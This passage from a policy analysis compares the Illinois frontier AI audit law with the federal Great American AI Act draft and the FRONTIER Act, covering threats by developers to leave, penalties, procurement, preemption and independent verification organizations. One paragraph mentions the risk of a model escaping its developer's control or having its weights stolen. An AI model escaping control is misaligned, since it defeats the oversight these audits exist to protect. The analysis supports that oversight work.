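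Brundage and colleagues warn that without credible audits, careful developers spend more on safety while less careful ones make similar claims at lower cost. Auditing each company against its own promises could worsen this competitive disadvantage. A developer that promises specific tests risks a penalty if it misses one, while a rival that promises only to "consider" testing does not. After a few years, the careful developer's lawyers might recommend the rival's wording.

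European law avoids this problem by auditing platforms against duties that legislators wrote, which the platforms can't rewrite to make them easier to meet. Compact's *Navigating the next phase of the Digital Services Act* reports that the second round of audits covered 23 large platforms and search engines and found problems with transparency and user protection.

Vague frameworks are therefore a greater danger to the Illinois Act than companies leaving. If a large developer left, Illinois would lose that developer's audit altogether, but leaving would be expensive for the company and everyone would notice. A developer could legally weaken its framework at almost no cost in a routine yearly update that few outsiders would read closely.

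### How a threat could work without being carried out

Suppose an audit report in 2029 finds that a developer broke its framework, and the Attorney General's office prepares to sue. State agencies, universities and large employers all use the company's models, and it privately tells the governor's staff that it is reconsidering whether to stay in Illinois. The Attorney General accepts a promise to improve and drops the case. The public sees a settlement but never learns about the threat.

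On the figures above, the Attorney General should not have believed the company, because a business that makes $128 million a year in Illinois would not leave to avoid a $1 million penalty. But the state can only guess at that profit, which the company knows. The state would also gain only $1 million by winning, so even a slight chance of upsetting thousands of businesses could make it reluctant to enforce the law.

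No prosecutor has faced this choice yet, because the audit duty doesn't begin until 2028. If the Attorney General brings few cases after that, it will be hard to tell whether threats to leave are the reason. The expense of suing a company with a large legal budget could also explain it, as could any ambiguity in the framework's wording.

There is more evidence about the legislature. In May, lawmakers adopted a later start date and looser disclosure rules. Capitol News Illinois traces the amendments partly to the state emergency agency and to the Secure AI Project, which wanted the audit, although one would also expect such changes from a successful threat to leave.

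Some of the changes also made the audit stricter. The Senate's Republican leader, John Curran, complained on May 13 that nothing in the bill would stop a next-door neighbor from working as an auditor, according to the newspaper group CNHI. The amendments then added rules on auditors' qualifications.

The debate over keeping the audit was mainly about whether anyone could perform it. Representative Didech told Capitol News Illinois that a working group of lawmakers had looked into this and that the growing number of specialist firms, along with the large accounting firms, had made them "comfortable keeping it in the bill." Jeremy Kudon of the American Innovators Network objected that the audit broke with a plan for three states to follow the same framework, but neither he nor Didech argued about whether companies would leave.

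Companies influenced the Illinois Act, and the public record suggests they did so through ordinary lobbying. Anthropic supported the bill and asked for changes, which probably gave it more influence than threatening to leave the state would have. A company may still have made such a threat in private.

Other states have weakened AI laws without any company leaving. The NYU Stern Center for Business and Human Rights says New York dropped its audit requirement after months of negotiations that industry heavily influenced. In Colorado, according to Akerman, Elon Musk's company xAI sued to block a 2024 law against discrimination by AI systems, and the federal government joined the lawsuit. The state repealed the law before it took effect and replaced it with a narrower one. Akerman thinks this might have happened without the lawsuit, because the governor had doubts about the law from the start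 and the industry had lobbied against it for years.

Meta and TikTok have also gone to court in Europe without leaving. They challenged the fees that the European Commission charges the largest platforms to pay for supervising them. The fees totaled €58.2 million in 2024, according to Euronews (2025). A company can fight a rule in court while still earning money under it, so a lawsuit is a more believable threat than leaving.

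Akerman expects Illinois to hold firmer than Colorado because Governor Pritzker is enthusiastic about the Act and almost every legislator voted for it. It also thinks courts are unlikely to seriously consider a challenge before the middle of 2027. In spring 2027, legislators could still postpone the audits, so any company that wants a delay would have good reason to prepare a lawsuit by then, whether or not it expected to win.

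### A blocked model could still harm people in Illinois

A company that left Illinois would lose its customers there but reduce the danger very little. Illinois accounts for about 0.8 percent of worldwide Claude use, according to the usage figures above. If every user were equally likely to misuse the model, more than 99 percent of the risk would come from people elsewhere, and geoblocking Illinois would not stop them.

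Some of the risks don't involve customers. A model might escape its developer's control during testing in San Francisco, or a foreign government might steal its weights. The Act covers these risks, and its audit would examine how the company guards against them. If the company left Illinois, the state would lose the audit, and its residents would be no safer from an escaped or stolen model.

Even an official who cares only about safety has a reason to take a threat to leave seriously. If strict enforcement of the Act led a company to leave, Illinois might lose the audit and still face almost all the risk. The loss would be smaller if another state required the same audit, because the company would still have to undergo it and publish the report.

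### What states could do

Matching audit laws are the best protection against companies leaving. Crowell & Moring advises developers to build a single compliance program for California, New York and Illinois. Davis Wright Tremaine treats the three states' laws as a de facto national standard because it expects developers to operate in those states and nationwide. Illinois's audit requirement is the main exception to that standard. If Massachusetts adopts its nearly identical audit clause, a company will have to leave both states to avoid the requirement.

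Illinois could accept audits done under another state's law. Section 17 of the Act already lets the emergency agency accept compliance with an equivalent federal standard, if that standard also requires independent audits, but it doesn't cover state audits. A short amendment could require the agency to accept a Massachusetts report that met the Illinois requirements, which would cut developers' costs without weakening the audit.

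Matching laws also have drawbacks. Once several states share a text, any state that improves it makes its law differ from the others, which is OpenAI's complaint about Massachusetts. If all four states copied the Illinois audit exactly, a vague framework would pass the audit in all four.

Illinois could address vagueness more directly through its own purchasing. It could buy AI services only from developers that have published a current audit report and a framework with specific promises. A contract could require the developer to state which tests it runs, how long before release it finishes them and who can approve an exception. Courts generally give a state more freedom as a buyer than as a market regulator, so this condition would be fairly safe from a dormant Commerce Clause challenge.

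The condition would matter only if the state bought enough. Suppose Illinois agencies spent $20 million a year on one developer's models. At the same 20 percent margin, the developer would make a $4 million profit, more than the maximum penalty for a repeated violation. Cities and public universities could strengthen the condition by adopting it too.

Purchasing rules do little to keep a company in Illinois, though. A company that has decided to give up $128 million in profit will hardly stay for another $4 million. Heavy state purchasing could make a threat to leave more effective, because agencies that depended on one developer would press the Attorney General to avoid a dispute. Illinois could limit that danger by using at least two suppliers and making sure it could move work between them.

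Higher penalties would fix the incentive to skip the audit, but if they are too high, they could give developers a reason to leave Illinois. Suppose the state could fine a developer 1 percent of its worldwide revenue for any violation, which for Anthropic would be $800 million. Anthropic would do better to leave if it thought it had more than about a one-in-six chance of paying the fine each year. A fine that large for breaking a promise would also give developers a strong reason to promise nothing specific.

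It would be better to raise the penalty only for failing to have an audit or publish the report. These duties are clear, so an honest company has little to fear from a large fine, and no company can avoid the fine by weakening its framework. The legislature could also base the fine on Illinois revenue. A fine of 10 percent of that revenue would cost Anthropic about $64 million, far more than an audit but half of what it would lose by leaving.

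None of these penalties would strengthen a weak promise. To do that, Illinois would have to set minimum requirements for the frameworks themselves. Didech's earlier bill, HB 4705, let the Attorney General make rules, according to the Illinois General Assembly's synopsis. With a similar power, the Attorney General could require every framework to include dated, measurable commitments on a few subjects, such as when testing must finish and who must approve a release. Transformer reported in May that some people were already discussing safety standards as a next step for the states. Standards would raise A by making the audit more demanding. But by the estimates above, the yearly cost could grow more than tenfold before Anthropic would gain by leaving.

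## How do federal proposals compare, and could they replace the Illinois audit?

A federal law could replace the Illinois audit, but Congress has not passed one. The two main proposals come from the same pair of House members, Jay Obernolte, a California Republican, and Lori Trahan, a Massachusetts Democrat. Both would have outsiders judge whether a company's safety measures are good enough, which Illinois does not require. Both would also override, or preempt, state laws like the Illinois Act.

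Section 17 of the Illinois Act lets a developer comply by following a federal standard instead, provided the standard is about as strict. No federal measure now in force appears to qualify.

### The June discussion draft

Obernolte and Trahan released the *Great American Artificial Intelligence Act of 2026* (U.S. House of Representatives, 2026) on June 4, eight days after the Illinois House passed SB 315. It was a discussion draft, which sponsors publish for comment before introducing a bill. It ran to 269 pages, according to Roll Call (2026), and also covered jobs, education, cybersecurity and research.

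Under the draft, the Commerce Department's Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI) would license independent verification organizations (IVOs). Developers with more than $500 million in yearly revenue would have to hire a licensed IVO within a year of the law's enactment. Every six months, the IVO would check whether the developer had followed the law and its own safety framework. It would also judge whether the framework and the developer's safeguards were adequate.

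Under the draft, a company's safeguards are adequate if a model's expected benefits outweigh its catastrophic risk, taking into account how likely and how large each is. Suppose an IVO expects a model to bring $20 billion in benefits and sees a 1 percent chance that it will contribute to a disaster costing $1 trillion. The expected harm is $10 billion, so the model passes. At 3 percent, the expected harm is $30 billion and the model fails. Nobody can yet tell a 1 percent risk from a 3 percent risk with any confidence, so two honest IVOs could reach opposite conclusions. The test would also let a very useful model pass with a risk that many people would refuse to accept.

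The IVO would recommend corrections, but the draft doesn't clearly require companies to make them. Transformer's *The best AI bill yet may not get far* points out this gap but describes the draft as stronger than the Illinois law. An aide to Trahan told Transformer that the bill later introduced would require companies to make exactly the corrections the IVO considered necessary.

The draft's preemption clause drew most of the opposition. According to the *Section-by-Section Summary* from Rep. Lori Trahan's office, it would override state and local laws that specifically target the development of AI models, but not laws on how people use or deploy AI. The override and the IVO requirement would both expire after three years. Transformer reported that the clause might also block some child-safety bills without an adequate federal replacement, while some senior Republicans thought it too narrow.

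The Washington Examiner's *The pitfalls facing the bipartisan AI regulation bill* (2026) describes objections from industry, civil society and labor groups. DLA Piper's *Unpacking the Great American AI Act* (2026) notes that the House Democrats' commission on AI opposed the draft within hours. ArentFox Schiff's *House GAAIA Discussion Draft Proposes Federal AI Governance Framework* reports that many observers did not expect the draft to get out of committee.

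### The FRONTIER Act

Seven weeks later, Obernolte and Trahan introduced a narrower bill with two more Republicans and two more Democrats. The bill grew out of the June draft, according to the Office of Rep. Jay Obernolte's *Obernolte, Trahan Introduce Bipartisan FRONTIER Act to Strengthen Oversight of Advanced AI* (2026). The U.S. House of Representatives' *FRONTIER Act* (2026), which some accounts call the FRONTIER AI Act, keeps the rules on catastrophic risk and drops most of the draft's other provisions.

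The bill separates the compliance audit from the judgment of adequacy. It would require a yearly audit of any frontier developer that, over the previous three years, took in more than $50 million and spent at least $1 billion on AI development. Companies with more than $5 billion in revenue and at least $10 billion in AI spending over three years would also need an IVO to assess them at least every six months. A new official, the Under Secretary of Commerce for AI Security, would license the IVOs, but the yearly auditors would not need a license.

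The audit clause is largely the same as the Illinois one, with two useful changes. Auditors would have a right to see a company's staff and systems as well as its materials. A developer that redacted a published document would also have to send the Under Secretary the full version. This requirement would probably cover the audit report, although another clause entitles the Under Secretary only to a redacted copy on request. The audit's scope is a little narrower than in Illinois, because the federal auditor would check only compliance with the framework.

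The bill's most important improvement on the Illinois mandate is that the Under Secretary would set minimum requirements for the frameworks. Those requirements could rule out the vague promises that weaken the Illinois audit. However, the bill does not specify their content, and weak requirements would leave the problem in place.

Suppose the fictional Lakeshore AI were large enough to need an IVO. On March 1 the IVO reports to Lakeshore and the Under Secretary that the company's cyberattack tests are too easy, and recommends harder ones. Lakeshore has until March 15 to tell the IVO what it has done or will do. The IVO then has seven days to give a signed opinion on whether that is enough. By March 31 Lakeshore must send the Under Secretary a report that includes this opinion, and publish a redacted copy of the original assessment.

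If Lakeshore refuses to run harder tests, it may not have broken the law. The bill as introduced in the U.S. House of Representatives contains no clause like the one Trahan's aide described. It penalizes a company for failing to hire an IVO, denying it access or not responding to its report, but not for rejecting its advice. The Commerce Department would have to write rules on "circumstances mandating corrective action or loss of license", which might make some recommendations binding. But only IVOs hold licenses under the bill, so a company could argue that those rules cover only the IVOs' conduct.

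An IVO would have a good reason to report the problems it found. It would lose its license if a model it had verified proved to have inadequate safeguards, unless it had identified the problem and recommended an adequate fix that the company didn't make. This would partly offset the IVO's incentive to please the developer, which would still choose it from the licensed IVOs and presumably pay for its work.

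The bill would let the federal government suspend work on an AI model in the most urgent cases, a power that Illinois lacks. An IVO that found an imminent catastrophic risk would have to tell the Secretary of Commerce within 72 hours. The Secretary could then suspend a model's development, release or internal use for up to 45 days. After a finding backed by written reasons, the Secretary could extend the suspension by 90 days at a time. Violating a suspension order could cost $10 million a day, and willful violators could go to prison for up to ten years.

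LegiScan's *US HB9925* (2026) shows that the House referred the bill to two committees on July 23. In October, Kalkar and colleagues still listed it as introduced, and neither chamber appears to have voted on it since. If the bill does not become law before the current Congress ends on January 3, 2027, its sponsors will have to reintroduce it.

| | Illinois Act | Great American AI Act draft | FRONTIER Act |
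|---|---|---|---|
| Companies that need outside review | Over $500 million in revenue in a year | Same | Audit: over $50 million in revenue and at least $1 billion in AI spending over three years. IVO: over $5 billion and at least $10 billion |
| Who licenses the assessors | Nobody | CAISI | Under Secretary of Commerce, for IVOs only |
| What they judge | Compliance | Compliance and adequacy | Auditor judges compliance, IVO judges adequacy |
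| How often | Yearly | Every six months | Audit yearly, IVO at least every six months |
| Do recommendations bind? | No | Not unless later rules say so | Not unless later rules say so |
| Deadline for most incident reports | 72 hours | 15 days | 72 hours |
| Maximum penalty | $1 million, then $3 million for each later violation | $1 million per violation per day | $1 million per violation per day, more for defying an emergency order |
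| Effect on state law | None on other states | Overrides laws on AI model development for three years | Overrides rules on audits, safety disclosures and incident reports, with no end date |
| Status in December 2026 | Law, audits begin in 2028 | Not introduced in this form | In House committees |

A company might save money by refusing the audit in Illinois, but it could not under either federal text, because the daily penalties for a violation that lasted a year could total $365 million.

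### What would happen to the Illinois audit

The FRONTIER Act would bar states from imposing "new substantive obligations" on AI developers regarding third-party auditing, disclosures about catastrophic risk, or incident reporting. These three subjects cover most of the Illinois Act. Its whistleblower protections would probably survive because they fall outside all three.

A court would probably find that the bill overrides the Illinois audit, but the word "new" creates some doubt. Illinois could argue that "new" exempts laws passed before the federal one. The word could also mean obligations beyond those in the federal law, in which case Illinois might keep the parts of its audit that match. However, the bill forbids states to "adopt or enforce" such requirements, and a ban on enforcement would add little if it applied only to laws that states could no longer adopt. Uniformity, which DLA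 Piper lists among the sponsors' main reasons for the June draft, also favors overriding the Illinois audit. Congress could settle the matter by deleting "new".

Preemption would also begin before the federal audits did. The bill sets no separate date for preemption, so it would apply from enactment, while developers would have a year to publish a framework and hire an auditor. If the next Congress passed the same text and the president signed it on July 1, 2027, Illinois would lose its audit requirement six months before the first audit was due, and companies would have until July 1, 2028, to hire an auditor under the federal law.

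The IVO assessments would start even later, because a very large developer would not need an IVO until a year after the Under Secretary first licensed one with capacity for the work. If that happened in March 2028, the duty would begin in March 2029. If no Under Secretary ever licensed a suitable IVO, the duty would never begin, and states would still be unable to impose a similar duty of their own.

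Some developers would fall under neither system. A company with a frontier model, $600 million in yearly revenue and $700 million in AI spending over three years would need an audit under the Illinois law but would fall below the federal spending threshold. The preemption clause protects AI developers of every size, so Illinois could not require the audit. The Under Secretary could raise the federal thresholds but not lower them.

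Illinois would keep some influence. The bill lets states decide how they buy AI, so Illinois could still set audit conditions in its own contracts. The state's Attorney General could also opt in to receive federal reports and sue developers under the federal law. That law's penalties of $1 million a day might give the Attorney General more power than the Illinois Act does, although a federal lawsuit over the same violation would take priority.

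### What the president has done

The Trump administration has opposed state AI laws without supporting strict federal ones. Axios' *What's inside the House draft bill to regulate AI* (2026) reported in June that the White House had been skeptical of imposing strict requirements on companies.

In December 2025 President Trump signed an executive order directing the Justice Department to form a task force to challenge state AI laws in court, and the Commerce Department to identify state laws it considered too burdensome. The order also threatened some states with the loss of federal broadband money. An executive order cannot cancel a state law by itself, so the administration has to persuade a court that the law is invalid or persuade Congress to override it.

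The Justice Department has since joined xAI's lawsuit against Colorado, but it doesn't appear to have sued Illinois over the audit. The Colorado case is a poor guide to how a suit against Illinois would go, because Colorado's law dealt with decisions about individuals, such as who gets a job, and not with catastrophic risk.

In late May 2026, Trump made a last-minute decision to pull an executive order on vetting new AI models. Transformer reported that his chief of staff, the Treasury secretary and the national cyber director revived it over David Sacks's objections, and that Trump signed it within days. The order set up voluntary government testing of frontier models, with early access to those that have advanced cyberattack abilities. OpenAI said it would take part.

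Government testing could find a danger that an Illinois auditor would never look for. But companies can decline the testing, and it doesn't check whether they keep their promises. Dave Kasten, a policy expert quoted in Transformer, called the 30-day review period a reasonable compromise but was more concerned about models that companies use internally before release. Anthropic's staff had been using its Mythos model for about a month before the government knew about it. The Illinois Act covers internal use, and its auditors will check whether companies send the state their summaries of the risk from that use.

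Congress could still override state AI laws through a bill on another subject. In July 2025 the Senate voted 99 to 1 to remove a ban on state AI regulation from a budget bill, and that December supporters of preemption failed to add it to the annual defense bill. It is unclear whether the final text of the 2026 defense bill will include preemption.

### How Section 17 would work

Section 17 of the Illinois Act would let the state accept a federal rule without being forced to. The state emergency agency must designate any federal law, regulation or guidance document that meets these conditions:

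1. Its standards for reporting critical safety incidents are substantially equivalent to the Illinois ones, or stricter. The reports don't have to go to Illinois.
2. Its purpose is to assess, detect or mitigate catastrophic risk in ways substantially equivalent to the Illinois Act.
3. It requires large developers to undergo independent third-party audits of their catastrophic risk assessments and incident reporting, with requirements substantially equivalent to the Illinois ones, or stricter.

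A developer that wanted to use the federal rule would declare this to the agency. Illinois would then treat the developer as complying with the state Act to the extent that it met the federal requirements. Failing to meet them would also violate the Illinois Act. The developer could return to the Illinois rules at any time by withdrawing its declaration.

The third condition calls for an audit of incident reporting, but the Illinois audit covers only Section 10, and the duty to report incidents is in Section 15. Read strictly, the condition would require a federal audit to cover more than the Illinois audit does. The agency could avoid that result by accepting a federal audit that covers incidents through the framework, as the Illinois audit does.

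The December 2025 order fails these conditions because it sets no safety standards. The June 2026 order fails the third condition because its reviews are voluntary and federal agencies conduct them. The critic Dean Ball complained that the administration was classifying the details of how the reviews would work, which would make it hard for Illinois to compare them with its own rules.

The Great American AI Act draft would easily count as "substantially equivalent" to the Illinois Act on audits, but might not on incident reports. It gives developers 15 days to report an incident, five times as long as Illinois allows, but it covers more incidents. For example, developers would have to report the theft of a model's weights even if nobody was hurt, which the Illinois Act doesn't require. The agency would have to decide whether slower reports of more incidents met the standard, and a cautious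 agency would probably decide they didn't.

The FRONTIER Act comes closest to meeting every condition. It has the same 72-hour deadline, covers the same thefts as the June draft, and would require a very similar audit, plus an independent evaluation for the largest companies. One weakness is that, unlike the June draft and the Illinois Act, it doesn't list managing the risks of internal use as a separate framework topic. This difference seems too small to disqualify it, especially since the IVOs would have to assess those risks.

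If the FRONTIER Act passed as written, though, Section 17 would hardly matter, because Illinois could no longer enforce its own audit. The section would be far more useful if Congress set a national standard without overriding the states. Illinois might even be able to use it without action by Congress. Section 17 also covers guidance documents, so CAISI could publish a voluntary standard that called for independent audits and prompt incident reports, and Illinois could designate it. A company that chose that standard would then have to follow it under Illinois law.

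### The case for one national rule

A developer could not avoid a national audit by leaving a single state such as Illinois. A national audit would also settle the legal dispute over how far one state may regulate conduct in another, because Congress has clear power over interstate commerce.

Supporters also want a single standard. American Action Forum's *Breaking Down the Great American Artificial Intelligence Act* sets out the argument that consistent national rules would support innovation better than a growing patchwork of state laws. The state laws enacted so far are so similar that they do not yet seriously burden frontier developers.

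The strongest argument for a federal system is expertise. Much of what experts know about building nuclear weapons is classified, and a state auditor without a security clearance could not properly judge whether a model gives dangerous help with building one. The June draft would have CAISI work with the Defense Department and intelligence agencies, and would authorize $100 million a year for the center. Illinois has nothing comparable. This expertise matters a great deal for judging whether a company's test was good enough, but less for a compliance audit, since an auditor can check whether the company ran a promised test without knowing how to build a bomb.

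### The case for state action

The states' best argument is that they have already passed laws, while Congress has not. Giving up the state laws for a promised federal one is risky because Congress might never pass it.

A federal law could also be weaker than it looks. The FRONTIER Act would depend heavily on officials appointed by an administration that has resisted strict rules. They would write the minimum requirements for frameworks, decide which IVOs to license and judge when a risk was imminent. If they neglected these duties, no state could make up for it under the bill, whereas another state could make up for an Illinois official who neglected that state's law.

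Preemption would also stop states from building on one another's laws, as Illinois and the Massachusetts Senate have done. Transformer argues that under the June draft, only Congress could tighten the rules further, and no attempt there has yet succeeded. Americans for Responsible Innovation and the Alliance for Secure AI, two groups that favor regulation, opposed that draft.

Anton Leicht, a writer on AI policy, argues instead that passing the June draft would start building the federal institutions the country urgently needs, while waiting for a better bill would lose time. This is a strong point if AI is advancing as fast as METR's figures suggest. CAISI would need time to learn to license IVOs, and a flawed law in 2027 might do more good than a perfect one in 2029.

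On paper, the FRONTIER Act is a better audit law than the Illinois one. It sets minimum standards for frameworks, gives auditors more access and imposes substantial penalties. Its main fault is that it would remove state audits before anyone knew whether the federal ones worked. Congress could fix this by delaying preemption until developers had published their first federal audits and the Under Secretary had licensed enough IVOs to assess the largest companies. Companies would face two sets of rules for a year or two, but the audits are so similar that one auditor could probably do most of the work for both.

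### Could a company move abroad?

Companies could still go abroad to avoid a national rule, but moving their headquarters would not be enough. The FRONTIER Act covers developers that operate in "interstate or foreign commerce", so a company that moved from San Francisco to London and kept selling to Americans would still need an audit. To avoid the audit, it would have to give up its American customers and probably its American data centers.

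Leaving the United States would cost far more than leaving Illinois. On the earlier estimates of its US revenue and profit margin, Anthropic would lose about $3.5 billion a year. A $10 million audit and two IVO assessments at $5 million each would cost $20 million. Even at ten times that cost, leaving would make no financial sense. It might if the company's best model faced a long suspension, but the company would also have to find a country with enough computing power and looser rules. The European Union, the largest alternative market, has its own requirements for the most powerful models.

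Foreign developers with few American customers are harder to regulate. A laboratory in Beijing could publish a model's weights, and Americans could download them even if the laboratory had no office or revenue in the United States. The bill might legally cover that laboratory, because people would be using its model in American commerce, but the government would struggle to make it hire an auditor or to collect a fine. Illinois would have the same problem, so this is a reason to seek international agreements rather than to prefer state audits to federal ones.
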